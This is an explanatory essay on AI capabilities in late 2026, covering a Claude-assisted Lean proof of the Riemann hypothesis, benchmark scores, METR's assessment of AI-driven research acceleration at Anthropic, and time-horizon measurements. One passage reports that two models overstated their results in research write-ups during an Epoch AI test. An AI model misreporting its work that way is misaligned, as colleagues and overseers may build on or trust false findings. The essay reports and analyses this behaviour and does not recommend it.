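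Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis on 20 November 2026. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* reports that on the same day he and Buckmaster announced a stronger solution to Navier–Stokes, one that needs no outside force (explained in a post by the mathematician Terence Tao). The Riemann proof drew far more attention. Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) reports that it consists of about 17 million lines of Lean code in 175,187 files and took about six weeks of work with Claude. International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) adds that Alpöge used an internal version of Claude. Accounts of the proof give the effort in weeks rather than tokens, so it is hard to compare with OpenAI's.

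Levent Alpöge, a specialist in the subject, set the direction of this proof. In a letter quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, he says that he chose to combine two ideas that had worked in a simplified version of the problem. He says Claude then made dozens of advances that astonished him and "far outpaced me near the finish line". He does not yet understand every argument in the proof, and James Maynard, a Fields medallist at Oxford, said that nobody does. The evidence for this division of labour is mainly Alpöge's own account, and his employer had sold shares to the public that same week, but the correctness of the proof does not depend on his account.

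Few people had expected the proof so soon. About five weeks earlier, Tao had suggested that it needed something beyond current AI and might come in 2050. Superforecasters, people with strong records of prediction, gave a 10 per cent chance that any further Millennium problem would be solved by the end of the year. They had underestimated AI before. In a 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave AI a 2.3 per cent chance of a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and it achieved one in July 2025 (Williams, 2026, *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*).

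People had for decades named the Riemann hypothesis as a future test of very advanced AI. That makes it harder to suspect that AI was picking off famous problems that happened to suit it, as a sceptic reasonably could after earlier results. A sceptic could also suspect that AI only recombines what mathematicians already know. In Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge*, the Oxford mathematician Jonathan Keating said that OpenAI's October proof of a weaker version, the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, used many ideas that people had toyed with but never put together. At first glance, he found the approach in the November proof "completely different", though specialists have barely begun to digest that proof.

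### Two hypotheses in computer science

In October, *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026) refuted two assumptions that theoretical computer scientists had relied on for years. The first concerns the 3SUM problem, which is to determine whether any three numbers in a list of n add up to zero. The known methods took roughly n² steps, and the 3SUM hypothesis was that no method could lower the exponent. The second assumption was that no method could lower the exponent of 3 for all-pairs shortest paths (APSP), which means finding the quickest route between every two points in a network.

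The new exponents are 1.9992 and 2.9995. These improvements are useless in practice, since for a list of a million numbers the first saves only about 1 per cent of the steps, before counting any extra overhead. But researchers had shown that many other problems must be slow to solve if the two hypotheses were true, and those arguments no longer establish that they are.

An internal Anthropic model, which the public can't use, produced the proof of the 3SUM result. The two human authors simplified and strengthened the proof, which would have been hard to do without understanding it. People can therefore explain why the result is true, which is not yet the case for the Riemann proof.

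### What a computer-checked proof guarantees

Mathematicians normally trust a proof because other specialists have read it. Nobody can read 17 million lines, so confidence in the Riemann proof rests on Lean. A Lean proof expresses every definition, statement and deduction as code. A small program called the kernel accepts a deduction only if it follows, by fixed logical rules, from the axioms or from something already accepted. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that the kernel is old-fashioned software that applies its rules literally, whereas a language model makes statistical predictions. Claude can hallucinate a step in a proof, but the kernel should reject it.

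If the kernel works properly and the code states the right theorem, the theorem follows from the axioms, but either condition can fail. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes a bug that let a very short, bogus proof of Fermat's Last Theorem show up as checked. The bug, since fixed, affected every stable version of Lean up to 4.33.1. A proof can also be valid but prove a slightly different statement from the one intended, perhaps because of a subtle mistake in a definition.

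The volunteers who examined the Riemann proof guarded against both. Their joint statement, which IT之家's *Anthropic 数学家 AI 攻克黎曼猜想？* (2026) reprints, describes four checks. Experts in number theory had vetted the statement of the hypothesis in Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics. Dozens of people compiled Alpöge's code and got the same output. Two independent tools confirmed that the theorem he had proved was exactly Mathlib's version. Several checkers written in different programming languages accepted the proof, and two of them have themselves been formally proved, relative to set theory, never to accept a false proof. For a false proof to pass, a bug like the one Trail of Bits found would have to occur in all the checkers, which is extremely unlikely.

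But a checked proof doesn't have to contain a discovery. The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it* reports that in September, dozens of Claude agents produced a complete Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days. Andrew Wiles had proved the theorem in the 1990s, so the agents were putting known mathematics into code. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London, who has a five-year grant to do the same job, said we learn nothing about mathematics from the result. The result does show that AI can carry out an enormous and exacting piece of work. Navier–Stokes and Riemann are stronger evidence of originality because nobody had published a proof for the agents to translate.

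### Benchmark scores

Famous proofs are poor tools for comparing models, so testers mostly rely on benchmarks. The research group Epoch AI runs FrontierMath, whose hardest level, Tier 4, contains research-level problems with answers that software can check. When Epoch launched the tier in July 2025, the best model solved about 5 per cent of them. In September 2026 GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 per cent on a revised version and solved the only remaining problem that no AI had solved, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). Epoch declared the tier saturated, meaning that its scores no longer distinguish the best models. The public can use Astra, so this evidence does not depend on a secret model.

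ARC-AGI-3 comes closer to testing everyday adaptability. Its small games come without instructions, so players must work out the rules and the goal by trial and error. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched it in March 2026, people could solve every game and the leading models scored under 1 per cent. By November, OpenAI's public model GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3 per cent on the standard setup and 100 per cent with a harness adapted for OpenAI's models. ARC Prize verified both results, which Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026). Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79 per cent on the standard setup.

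The 30-point difference came from the harness, so a critic and a company can quote very different scores for the same model and both be right. Both scores are far higher than March's. But people can solve all these games, so even a score of 100 per cent would only roughly match human performance, which is far from superintelligence.

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks into one scale. A simple average would be unfair to a model that had taken only the hard tests. Epoch instead treats each model as having a single level of ability, C, and each benchmark as having a difficulty, D, and a steepness, a. The expected score is then

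1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D))).

A model whose ability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50 per cent, and its score should approach 100 per cent as its ability rises. Software finds the ability and difficulty values that best fit all the known scores. This can place two models on the same scale even if they were tested on different benchmarks, provided that other models were tested on both.

The index's units are arbitrary, so changes in score are more informative than the scores themselves. In its newsletter of 11 November 2026, Epoch gave Claude Fable 5.2 a record score of 174, five points above the previous leader, GPT-6 Astra. The best score had been rising by about 14 points a year since September 2024, so this gain represents about four months' progress. Epoch soon found that GPT-6.2 Astra scored roughly the same as Fable. The index is good evidence that models are improving quickly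 on the tests it includes, but it is poor evidence about superintelligence, partly because a single score for each model hides how uneven its abilities are, which is what the argument is about.

### Mitchell's objections

The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell argues in The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence* that benchmark scores often exaggerate what AI can do.

One is contamination. If test questions, or very similar ones, were in a model's training data, a high score may reflect memory. GPT-4 did very well on programming problems from before 2021, when its training data ended, and much worse on later ones. Mitchell also objects that accuracy is weak evidence of robustness. Researchers at Apple added irrelevant details to school arithmetic problems, such as a remark that five of the kiwis someone had picked were rather small, and every model they tested did substantially worse. A system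 can also be right for the wrong reasons. In 2018 researchers reported that a neural network classified skin lesions accurately partly because photographs of malignant ones more often included a ruler.

Her examples involve older systems, and today's best models would probably solve the kiwi problem. The objections still apply to new benchmarks, but to some more than others. ARC-AGI-3's games are harder to memorise than a list of questions. FrontierMath's software checks only the answer, so a model can still get it right through a lucky guess or a faulty argument.

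A computer-checked proof of an open problem largely avoids two of these objections. There was no published proof of the Riemann hypothesis to memorise. The Navier–Stokes case is slightly less clear, because OpenAI says it can't rule out that de-identified data from Buckmaster and Alpöge's use of its products helped to improve its models. It considers this unlikely, and its Euler result differs from theirs. Lean also checks every step of a proof, which addresses the objection that a system can reach the right answer for the wrong reasons. Mitchell also complains that testers give AI exams designed for people who haven't memorised much of the internet, but this has little force here because everyone who had tried the problem had failed to solve it.

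A proof shows that a system succeeded once, but not how fragile it is or how often it fails. OpenAI set its agents to work on all the open Millennium problems, then moved them to the most promising one, Navier–Stokes, and published a solution. This was a sensible way to look for a proof, but nobody can calculate a success rate from it. The same model might also fail on a reworded school problem, which would not make the Navier–Stokes proof any less valid.

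### Why checkable answers matter so much

The best results are mostly in fields where software can check whether an answer is right. Developers can use these checks as the reward signal for reinforcement learning. If a model tries a problem 64 times and fails every time, it has no success to learn from, so developers need problems at the edge of what the model can do.

OpenAI's *Solving (some) formal math olympiad problems* describes an early version of this method. The researchers gave a language model statements of varying difficulty to prove in Lean. They added each proof that passed Lean's check to the model's training data, and the improved model could then prove harder statements. After eight rounds it solved 41.2 per cent of the problems on a benchmark where the previous best was 29.3 per cent. No person had to check the proofs, so the process could continue as long as there were suitable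 problems and computers to run it.

A checker also helps when people use the finished model. If a system solves a problem once in every thousand attempts, the chance of at least one success in 10,000 independent attempts is 1 − 0.999^10,000, or more than 99.99 per cent. The checker finds the success and discards the failures. Real agents share ideas, so their attempts aren't independent, but the same principle applies. Someone who asks the same system for advice about a job offer gets one answer, and no program can check whether it is any good.

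The raters who judge advice in training can prefer an answer that merely sounds convincing, and the results of following the advice may take years to appear. These problems could explain why systems advanced so much faster in mathematics than in ordinary judgement.

### Proteins, robots and the other fields

Two tests from November 2026 show what public general-purpose models can do when the answer depends on the physical world. In OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* (2026), GPT-6.2 designed proteins to attach to chosen target molecules, and laboratory tests found evidence of binding for five targets. About 11 per cent of the designs bound their targets, according to UA.News' *OpenAI says 11% of protein designs bound to targets* (2026), which summarises a report in Nature. Specialised biology models helped supply sequences and choose candidates.

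An 11 per cent success rate is much lower than the 97.6 per cent on FrontierMath, but a laboratory that can test a hundred designs would still expect about eleven to work. Chemists can check a protein, but doing so is far slower and more expensive than checking a proof in Lean, so there is much less feedback for training. Binding is only an early step towards a useful drug.

*Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026), by the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis, describes the robot test, which used a simulated humanoid and ten tasks. The best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 episodes. That is impressive for a system built mainly to handle text, though poor compared with a healthy adult. The result doesn't fit the explanation about checking as well, because software can score a simulated robot automatically. Developers may have put less effort into training these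 models to control bodies, in which case the score could rise quickly.

The evidence of superhuman ability is strong in mathematics, and it goes well beyond two famous proofs. OpenAI released 706 significant results in one batch in October, and AI has helped to solve hundreds of long-standing problems since September. Theoretical computer science now has a comparable example. However, Bostrom's definition requires the same sort of superiority in virtually all fields. No proof or benchmark here tests whether an AI system can negotiate a peace treaty, run a school or judge whom to trust better than the best people can. An unreleased model might have such ability, but these results don't establish that.

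People disagree about how far AI's mathematical ability will extend to other fields. Yudkowsky compared the Riemann proof to a private company announcing a million tons of partly enriched uranium, which is not yet a weapon but comes from a process that could lead to one. He expects the same methods to make AI very good at "anything you can definitely test". Understanding AI considers the possibility that AI could solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding. Both could be right, since nobody has a reliable test for a good wedding plan. AI research matters more, and developers there can test many improvements automatically, for example by measuring whether a change makes a model train faster.

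## Is AI speeding up its own development?

The companies argue that AI is starting to help build its successors, and that this help will grow until AI improves much faster than people alone could manage. They do not claim that today's chatbots are superintelligent. If their argument is right, a chatbot's wrong answer to the car wash question matters little, provided that the systems inside the laboratories can write training software, run experiments and find better ways to build models. The relevant evidence is therefore how fast the companies' models are improving and how much of the improvement is due to AI. Until late 2026, outsiders had little evidence beyond what the companies chose to publish.

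### METR's investigation of Anthropic

The best evidence comes from METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that studies the abilities and risks of advanced AI. On 5 November 2026, METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. According to Chan and Huamani in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, METR is funded by donations and takes no payment from AI companies, though the companies give it access to their models.

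Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR's researchers worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. The extracts in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* list the information the researchers could see, including benchmark scores of unreleased models, figures on training and computing power, headcounts, staff surveys and Anthropic's spending on running its own agents. They also interviewed about 15 key staff. Anthropic refused a few requests for data it considered too sensitive.

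The central measurement, by METR, uses Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025 the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Anthropic had earlier published a figure of 1.7. METR's is higher because it includes newer models, three of which, codenamed Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, finished training between July and October (The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*). The unreleased models make it hard to argue that progress jumped once, with a model called Mythos, and otherwise kept its old pace, though Mowshowitz points out that someone who looked only at public models could still argue this.

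METR's overall judgement is less precise than the index figure. Most project staff think that by October 2026 Anthropic was probably improving its models on "well-specified tasks" about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3, and METR says the team still disagrees about how to read the evidence. A 1.3-fold speedup would be easy to miss from outside, while a threefold speedup would mean Anthropic was doing three years' work, at the earlier pace, in one year.

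METR thinks AI is probably responsible for most of the acceleration and guesses, with a lot of uncertainty, that it accounts for about 80 per cent of the current speed-up. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. Staff told METR that AI mainly assists researchers and seldom contributes on its own, though METR saw some signs that this would change soon. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, as saying METR had concluded that AI "can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own".

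Outsiders can't check most of the assessment, which is its main weakness. METR submitted a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. McCandlish accepted that this makes METR's work harder to check, but said the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster. METR says that much of the removed evidence allows several plausible interpretations, and that the public has to rely on its judgement more than is ideal. The claim that scores have risen faster is fairly well documented, but readers mostly have to trust METR on the claim that AI is the main reason.

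### What 1.9 times means

Between October 2025 and October 2026, Anthropic progressed on benchmarks 1.9 times as fast as before (confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). It made about as much progress in that year as in the previous two.

METR measured one approximate doubling of Anthropic's pace, but the forecasts of imminent superintelligence depend on further doublings. If Anthropic stays at 1.9 times its old pace, the next two years will bring 3.8 years of progress at the old pace. If its pace doubles again in each of those years, they will bring about 11.

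The 80 per cent guess allows a rough estimate of AI's share. Anthropic's pace rose by 0.9 times its earlier rate, and 80 per cent of that is about 0.7. On the simplest reading, AI's help added about eight or nine months of progress, at the earlier pace, over the year. Without it, Anthropic would still have moved about 1.2 times as fast as before.

These findings all depend on the index, and ten points at the top of its scale may not represent the same amount of ability as ten points lower down. The acceleration could therefore be smaller or larger than it appears, depending on whether points have become easier or harder to gain. METR says its estimate might be too high, partly because the index consists of tasks that software or a language model can grade. It also says the estimate might be too low, because some of the growth rates have recently risen further and the index has at times understated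 how much more useful the models had become in the real world.

### Why the staff report much larger gains

In informal Slack polls, Anthropic employees who used the strongest internal model estimated that they were on average about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. A few months earlier, with a model called Mythos 5, they had reported half that figure. METR treated these answers as very weak evidence, because people put little effort into them and an individual's speedup is not the same as the company's. In a May 2026 review of an Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) had already criticised the sample size, wording and framing of a staff survey, and pointed to its own earlier research on how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such questions.

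Even if the employees were right, the company could be progressing only about twice as fast. Suppose researchers on a project spend half the time programming and half waiting for experiments to finish. If AI makes the programming 12 times faster, the project takes 1/24 + 1/2 of the old time, or about 54 per cent, so it goes 1.85 times as fast. Even if the programming took no time at all, the project would go only twice as fast.

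*If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, from the safety research group Redwood Research, makes a similar conversion. It estimates how much faster AI progress would be if AI were as useful as having every employee do everything four times faster, including meetings, thinking and writing. The author's best guess is 1.75 times as fast. By the rough calculation above, AI alone has raised Anthropic's pace to about 1.7 times what it was. If both estimates are right, Anthropic's staff were getting nearly a fourfold speed-up by October. The author thought a fourfold speed-up very unlikely for Mythos, and said that believing it would radically shorten his forecasts.

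In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic reports that its typical engineer added eight times as much code per day to the company's software in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the real gain in productivity, since it measures quantity, not quality. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, assumed that the new code was as good and as concise as the old, and used standard economic models to infer that coding agents had more than doubled a researcher's total output. Some of his colleagues disagree. His assumption about the code is generous, because language models can easily write long programs where short ones would do.

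The estimated speedup is 12 times by the employees' own account, eight times by lines of code, and about twice by benchmark progress. The estimates shrink as the measures get closer to research speed. A critic can fairly reject the first two as measures of research speed, so the benchmark estimate is the one worth debating.

### OpenAI's record of pretraining

OpenAI has published evidence about pretraining, the first stage of building a model, in which the model learns to predict text. On 22 November 2026 its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, released *Perplexity and Intelligence*, which records how well OpenAI's successive base models predict the company's own code. The measure is the average of −log p, the penalty that training is designed to reduce, computed on text that OpenAI keeps out of the training data.

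GPT-3.5, the basis of the original ChatGPT, scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. A model that scored about 0.76 started to produce groundbreaking mathematics. With natural logarithms, these scores mean that the models typically gave the correct next token a probability of 37, 40 and 47 per cent respectively. Pachocki argues that each of these seemingly small steps brought abilities that nobody could have predicted from the score.

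In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz notes that the perplexity score hardly changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, then fell steeply from GPT-5.3 onwards. METR's *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (November 2026) calculates that pretraining loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025. Standard scaling laws, the formulas that relate this loss to computing power and data, would suggest a slowdown.

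The figure of seven covers only pretraining, so it doesn't mean that OpenAI's models are improving seven times faster overall. From 2023 to late 2025, most of OpenAI's gains came from reasoning and other later training, which pretraining scores don't measure, so the comparison starts from a period when those scores were barely improving. Mowshowitz reports that Toby Ord, a philosopher who writes about AI, suspects the result is a measurement artefact, and that OpenAI admits the set of held-out data is small. OpenAI also changed how it splits text into tokens after GPT-4, which could distort comparisons across that change, but this would not explain the fall in 2026 if the later models all split text the same way.

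The record is good evidence that pretraining sped up in 2026. In a footnote to Pachocki's post, OpenAI attributes the acceleration mostly to long-term research and investment in computing, and "only in a smaller part to automation". It adds that AI has contributed meaningfully to the design of the most recent models.

### Google's slower result, and AI working alone

In October 2026, Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in AI development. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (October 2026), AI wrote most of the company's production code, but Google's internal index of AI capabilities had risen at a steady rate. About 88 per cent of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which Google attributed to more computing power and organisational investment.

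Yet in an interview published on 29 November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, a senior leader at Google DeepMind, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the laboratory's recent gains, as The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* reported. The situation may have changed within weeks, or he may have been using the term for any AI that helps researchers, as other executives do. The October report deserves more weight because it includes measurements. It also shows that a company can have AI do most of its coding without its models visibly improving any faster, so Anthropic's eightfold rise in code output would be weak evidence of acceleration without the benchmark scores.

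Two experiments tested whether AI can do research without human guidance. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), Epoch AI asked models to invent a training method as good as one that human researchers had recently found and the models had not seen. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 per cent of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2 per cent. Both models overstated their results in their write-ups, a serious fault in a researcher because colleagues may build on false findings. Two newer models did better without fully solving the task, but they already knew of the human method, so their scores are weaker evidence that they can invent one.

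In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents two unpublished research questions. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who had originally studied the questions rejected both results. Two questions are a very small sample, but the outcome is similar to Epoch's, and both fit what Anthropic's staff told METR. AI can take over much of the programming and running of experiments, while people still decide what to try and whether a result is sound.

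Neither experiment included Anthropic's or OpenAI's unreleased models, which might do much better, given how far they outperformed public models in mathematics. The experiments also tested the hardest part of the job, and a lab can speed up considerably by automating the easier parts.

### Other explanations for the speed-up

The pace of AI progress has nearly doubled before without AI doing the research. Epoch AI found that the best score on its index started rising 90 per cent faster in April 2024, around when companies turned to reinforcement learning and models that reason at length. In a separate analysis, Epoch AI found that progress accelerated on three of four measures of ability, apparently because of the same reasoning models. One good idea from human researchers can therefore produce a jump as large as the one METR measured.

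AI may have sped up its own development at Anthropic. Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* estimates that the model Mythos Preview represented more than eight months of ordinary progress, made in two months. Anthropic attributed that jump to human research, not to help from AI. METR allows for this, saying that other causes probably played a large part in the acceleration of late 2025. It attributes most of the acceleration to AI only as of October 2026.

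Increased spending may also explain some of the speed-up. Both Google and OpenAI credit investment for their recent gains, and these companies have grown enormously. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute at Anthropic, but a company can also buy more computing time for experiments, hire more researchers and pay for more training tasks. METR saw figures on headcount and computing, but the public can't see them and so can't tell how much of the remaining speed-up is due to spending.

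Anthropic may also have improved quickly because it was behind its rivals and could adopt methods they had already shown to work. METR notes that the company's growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually low, which would make later growth look faster by comparison. But catching up explains the latest gains less well than the early ones, because Claude Fable 5.2 now roughly ties for the highest score of any public model on Epoch's index, and Anthropic no longer has a clearly better public model to catch up to.

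These explanations reduce the share of the speed-up attributable to AI, but they don't eliminate it. METR knew of them when it guessed 80 per cent, and it had data on them that nobody else outside Anthropic has seen. Its researchers had also thought beforehand that a substantial acceleration would be surprising, so they were not looking for confirmation. AI probably made some real contribution, but any estimate of its exact share is close to guesswork.

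### From faster research to superintelligence

Faster research does not necessarily lead to an intelligence explosion. Suppose a company needs 12 months to build a new generation of models. Each generation makes research s times faster, but the next improvement of the same size is d times harder to find. The next generation then takes 12 × d/s months.

If s is 1.5 and d is 1.2, successive generations take 12, 9.6, 7.7 and 6.1 months, and the intervals keep shrinking. In theory, infinitely many generations would fit into 60 months, which is a mathematical version of Good's intelligence explosion. In practice, something would prevent this, such as the time needed to build data centres. If s is 1.2 and d is 1.5, the generations take 12, 15 and then almost 19 months, so progress slows down even though AI keeps making research faster.

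The pace METR measured already reflects any increase in difficulty, and it still rose. If AI caused most of the rise, s has recently been larger than d at Anthropic. One year of data is too little to show that this will last. Companies probably automated the easiest research tasks first, and s will fall if the remaining ones are much harder to automate.

METR looked for bottlenecks in four areas: new algorithms, computing power for training, computing power for experiments, and data. It saw no evidence that any of them would seriously hold Anthropic back in the next 12 months. METR said it was not confident in this conclusion and that its understanding had changed several times as it received more detailed information. Anthropic redacted the analysis, so outsiders can't tell how close METR came to the opposite conclusion.

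Experiments seem the most likely bottleneck. In the earlier example, instant programming made a project only twice as fast because the experiments still took as long. To speed it up more, AI would have to learn as much from fewer or smaller experiments, which means choosing them better than people do. Epoch's test measured something close to this skill, and the models it tested did badly.

Pachocki writes that pretraining could conceivably see a rapid series of advances "as soon as 2027", much as OpenAI's models went from little success on open mathematical problems to solving one after another. He argues that researchers in this field have often missed simple insights for years, so a system good at finding ideas could find many of them. He also concedes that the field relies more on experiment than mathematics does. A new training method may seem to work in a small model but fail in a large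 one, and researchers have to train the large model to find out.

The definition of superintelligence also requires breadth, and a laboratory could speed up its research tenfold and still produce a system that excels mainly at what its benchmarks measure. Pachocki's post contains a good reply. OpenAI improved its models' text prediction rather than designing each ability separately, and fluent conversation, reasoning and mathematics emerged with some further training. Continuing this approach might also produce wisdom and social skill. However, the latest abilities he mentions are in mathematics and cybersecurity, where software can often check the result, so they are weak evidence about other fields.

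The computer scientist Cal Newport rejects this argument. In *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, he says that nobody knows how to build a superintelligent machine, and that if one is possible at all, it is many key innovations away. He thinks the laboratories avoid this problem by claiming that their models will work out how to build one. He calls that a "warmed-over version" of a story futurists have told since the 1960s, and a way to discuss science fiction without engaging with technical details.

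He is right about the history, since Good made the argument in 1965, when no machine could hold a conversation. And no company has published a technical account of how self-improvement gets from today's models to superintelligence. The closest document, METR's full report, is mostly not public. A company could excuse any gap in its plan by arguing that future AI will supply the missing ideas.

But Newport wrote before METR's assessment came out, and there is now more evidence that AI contributes to the design of its successors. OpenAI and Anthropic both report that it does, and an outside investigator has tried to measure the effect. Newport also gives no reason why AI could not help find the key innovations he thinks are missing. An unreleased model found the central proof behind the 3SUM result in October, after specialists had missed it for years. His objection is still strong against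 anyone who treats the last step, from faster research to superintelligence, as already worked out.

### Forecasts

The AI Futures Project, which wrote the 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, brought its forecasts forward sharply on 10 November 2026. In its *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, all the contributors say that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will likely arrive in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown. Previously, even the contributor who expected it soonest gave it only a 50 per cent chance of arriving before 2029. Their estimates of the chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028 now range from 35 to 65 per cent. AI that capable would come close to Bostrom's definition of superintelligence.

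The group's main evidence is an estimate of how much AI is already speeding up research at one laboratory. If the estimate draws on METR's assessment, which had appeared five days earlier, the forecast has the same weaknesses, including the redactions and the range from 1.3 to 3. In that case, it should not count as separate evidence that superintelligence is near. The forecasting group Sentinel also moved its date for superhuman AI from 2031 to about 2028, according to Nextgov/FCW's *'I was seriously wrong'* (November 2026).

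Some people reach similar dates by extending the curves. Mowshowitz quotes Benjamin Todd, who extrapolated Anthropic's internal data and projected that Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027, with nearly full automation plausible by the end of that year. Such projections depend on the last tasks being no harder to automate than the earlier ones. Epoch's result for inventing new methods is a reason to doubt that.

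Experts have also recently underestimated the speed-up from AI. Ryan Greenblatt, who works on AI safety, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, according to Mowshowitz, and METR's own team had not expected a substantial one. OpenAI's target of March 2028 for an AI researcher is later than the AI Futures Project's dates. The company says it is making strong progress towards that target, the Indian Express reports. The 2027 forecast will be easier to judge than most of the executives' claims. If it is right, Anthropic or OpenAI should be able to hand its research to AI by the end of that year and see its models improve at least as fast as when people chose the experiments.

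## Why do scores on long tasks exceed success in everyday work?

Many forecasts of automated AI research start from METR's chart of time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. In May 2026 METR added Claude Mythos Preview to the chart, with a 50 per cent horizon of about 16 hours. Five months later, OpenAI's agents were failing at more than half of the two-to-four-hour tasks that the company's researchers gave them.

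Both figures can be right, because they come from different kinds of task and different ways of estimating how long people take. But the gap matters to anyone who expects AI to take over research in 2027, and some critics think it makes the chart nearly worthless as evidence.

### How METR measures a time horizon

Kwa, Ziegler and colleagues introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). METR hires people to do a set of tasks, mostly in programming, machine learning and cybersecurity, and times them. These people have about five years' experience on average, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times of successful attempts, so if one person finished in two hours and another in eight, it counts as a four-hour task. Where METR has no reliable timings, it uses estimates.

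The model then attempts each task six times in a harness. Software scores the attempts, and staff review any that look like cheating. Finally, METR fits a curve that predicts the chance of success, p, on a task that takes people t hours:

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^k)

Here h is the 50 per cent horizon, because p is 1/2 when t equals h. The value of k sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. This is the same S-shaped logistic curve that Epoch uses for its index, with the logarithm of task length as the difficulty. Software finds the h and k that best fit the model's results. The 80 per cent horizon is the task length at which the curve passes 80 per cent.

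A 16-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people about 16 hours, which agents usually finish several times faster. The 50 per cent success rate at a model's horizon is an average across tasks, and the rate on individual tasks varies widely. On tasks of roughly GPT-5's horizon, about 2 hours 17 minutes, METR found that the model always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

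Horizons have grown quickly. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives horizons of about 30 seconds for GPT-3.5, 4 minutes for GPT-4, 3 hours for GPT-5 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. The horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. Using a larger set of tasks, METR estimated a doubling time of 131 days since 2023. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who has since joined METR, guessed that the best horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. In March she published *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026).

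The newest figures are also the least certain. The 95 per cent confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. Only 31 of METR's 228 tasks take people eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on just five of those. The results also depend on how METR analyses the data. When it corrected a modelling mistake in early 2026, the 50 per cent horizons of recent models fell by up to 20 per cent (METR, 2026). METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with this set of tasks, so Mythos was at the limit of what they could reliably measure.

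On 20 November 2026 METR published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), an update with much longer and more open-ended tasks. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review, some abilities are still growing exponentially, but the models are weaker at tasks that need judgement than at coding. METR asked the models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Researchers have to decide what is worth testing and whether an argument is sound, so these results are directly relevant to the forecasts for 2027.

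### From 16 hours to 10 minutes

The newsletter Faster, Please! gives Mythos's 50 per cent horizon as roughly 16 hours in *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it*. The technology writer Ramez Naam puts the 80 per cent horizon at 4 hours in *The Real World vs the Graphs*. These two numbers determine the whole curve of success rate against task length.

The calculation is easiest with odds, the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. A 50 per cent chance means odds of 1 to 1, and an 80 per cent chance means odds of 4 to 1. Mythos's odds therefore rise fourfold when a task is a quarter as long, so k equals 1. On this curve, the odds of success on a task of t hours are 16/t, so halving a task's length doubles the odds. A 99 per cent chance means odds of 99 to 1, which the curve reaches at 16/99 hours, or about 10 minutes.

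An AI system could complete half of the tasks that take a person two days and still fail one in a hundred of those that take a person 10 minutes. Someone who gave it 50 of these 10-minute tasks a day would see a failure about every other day.

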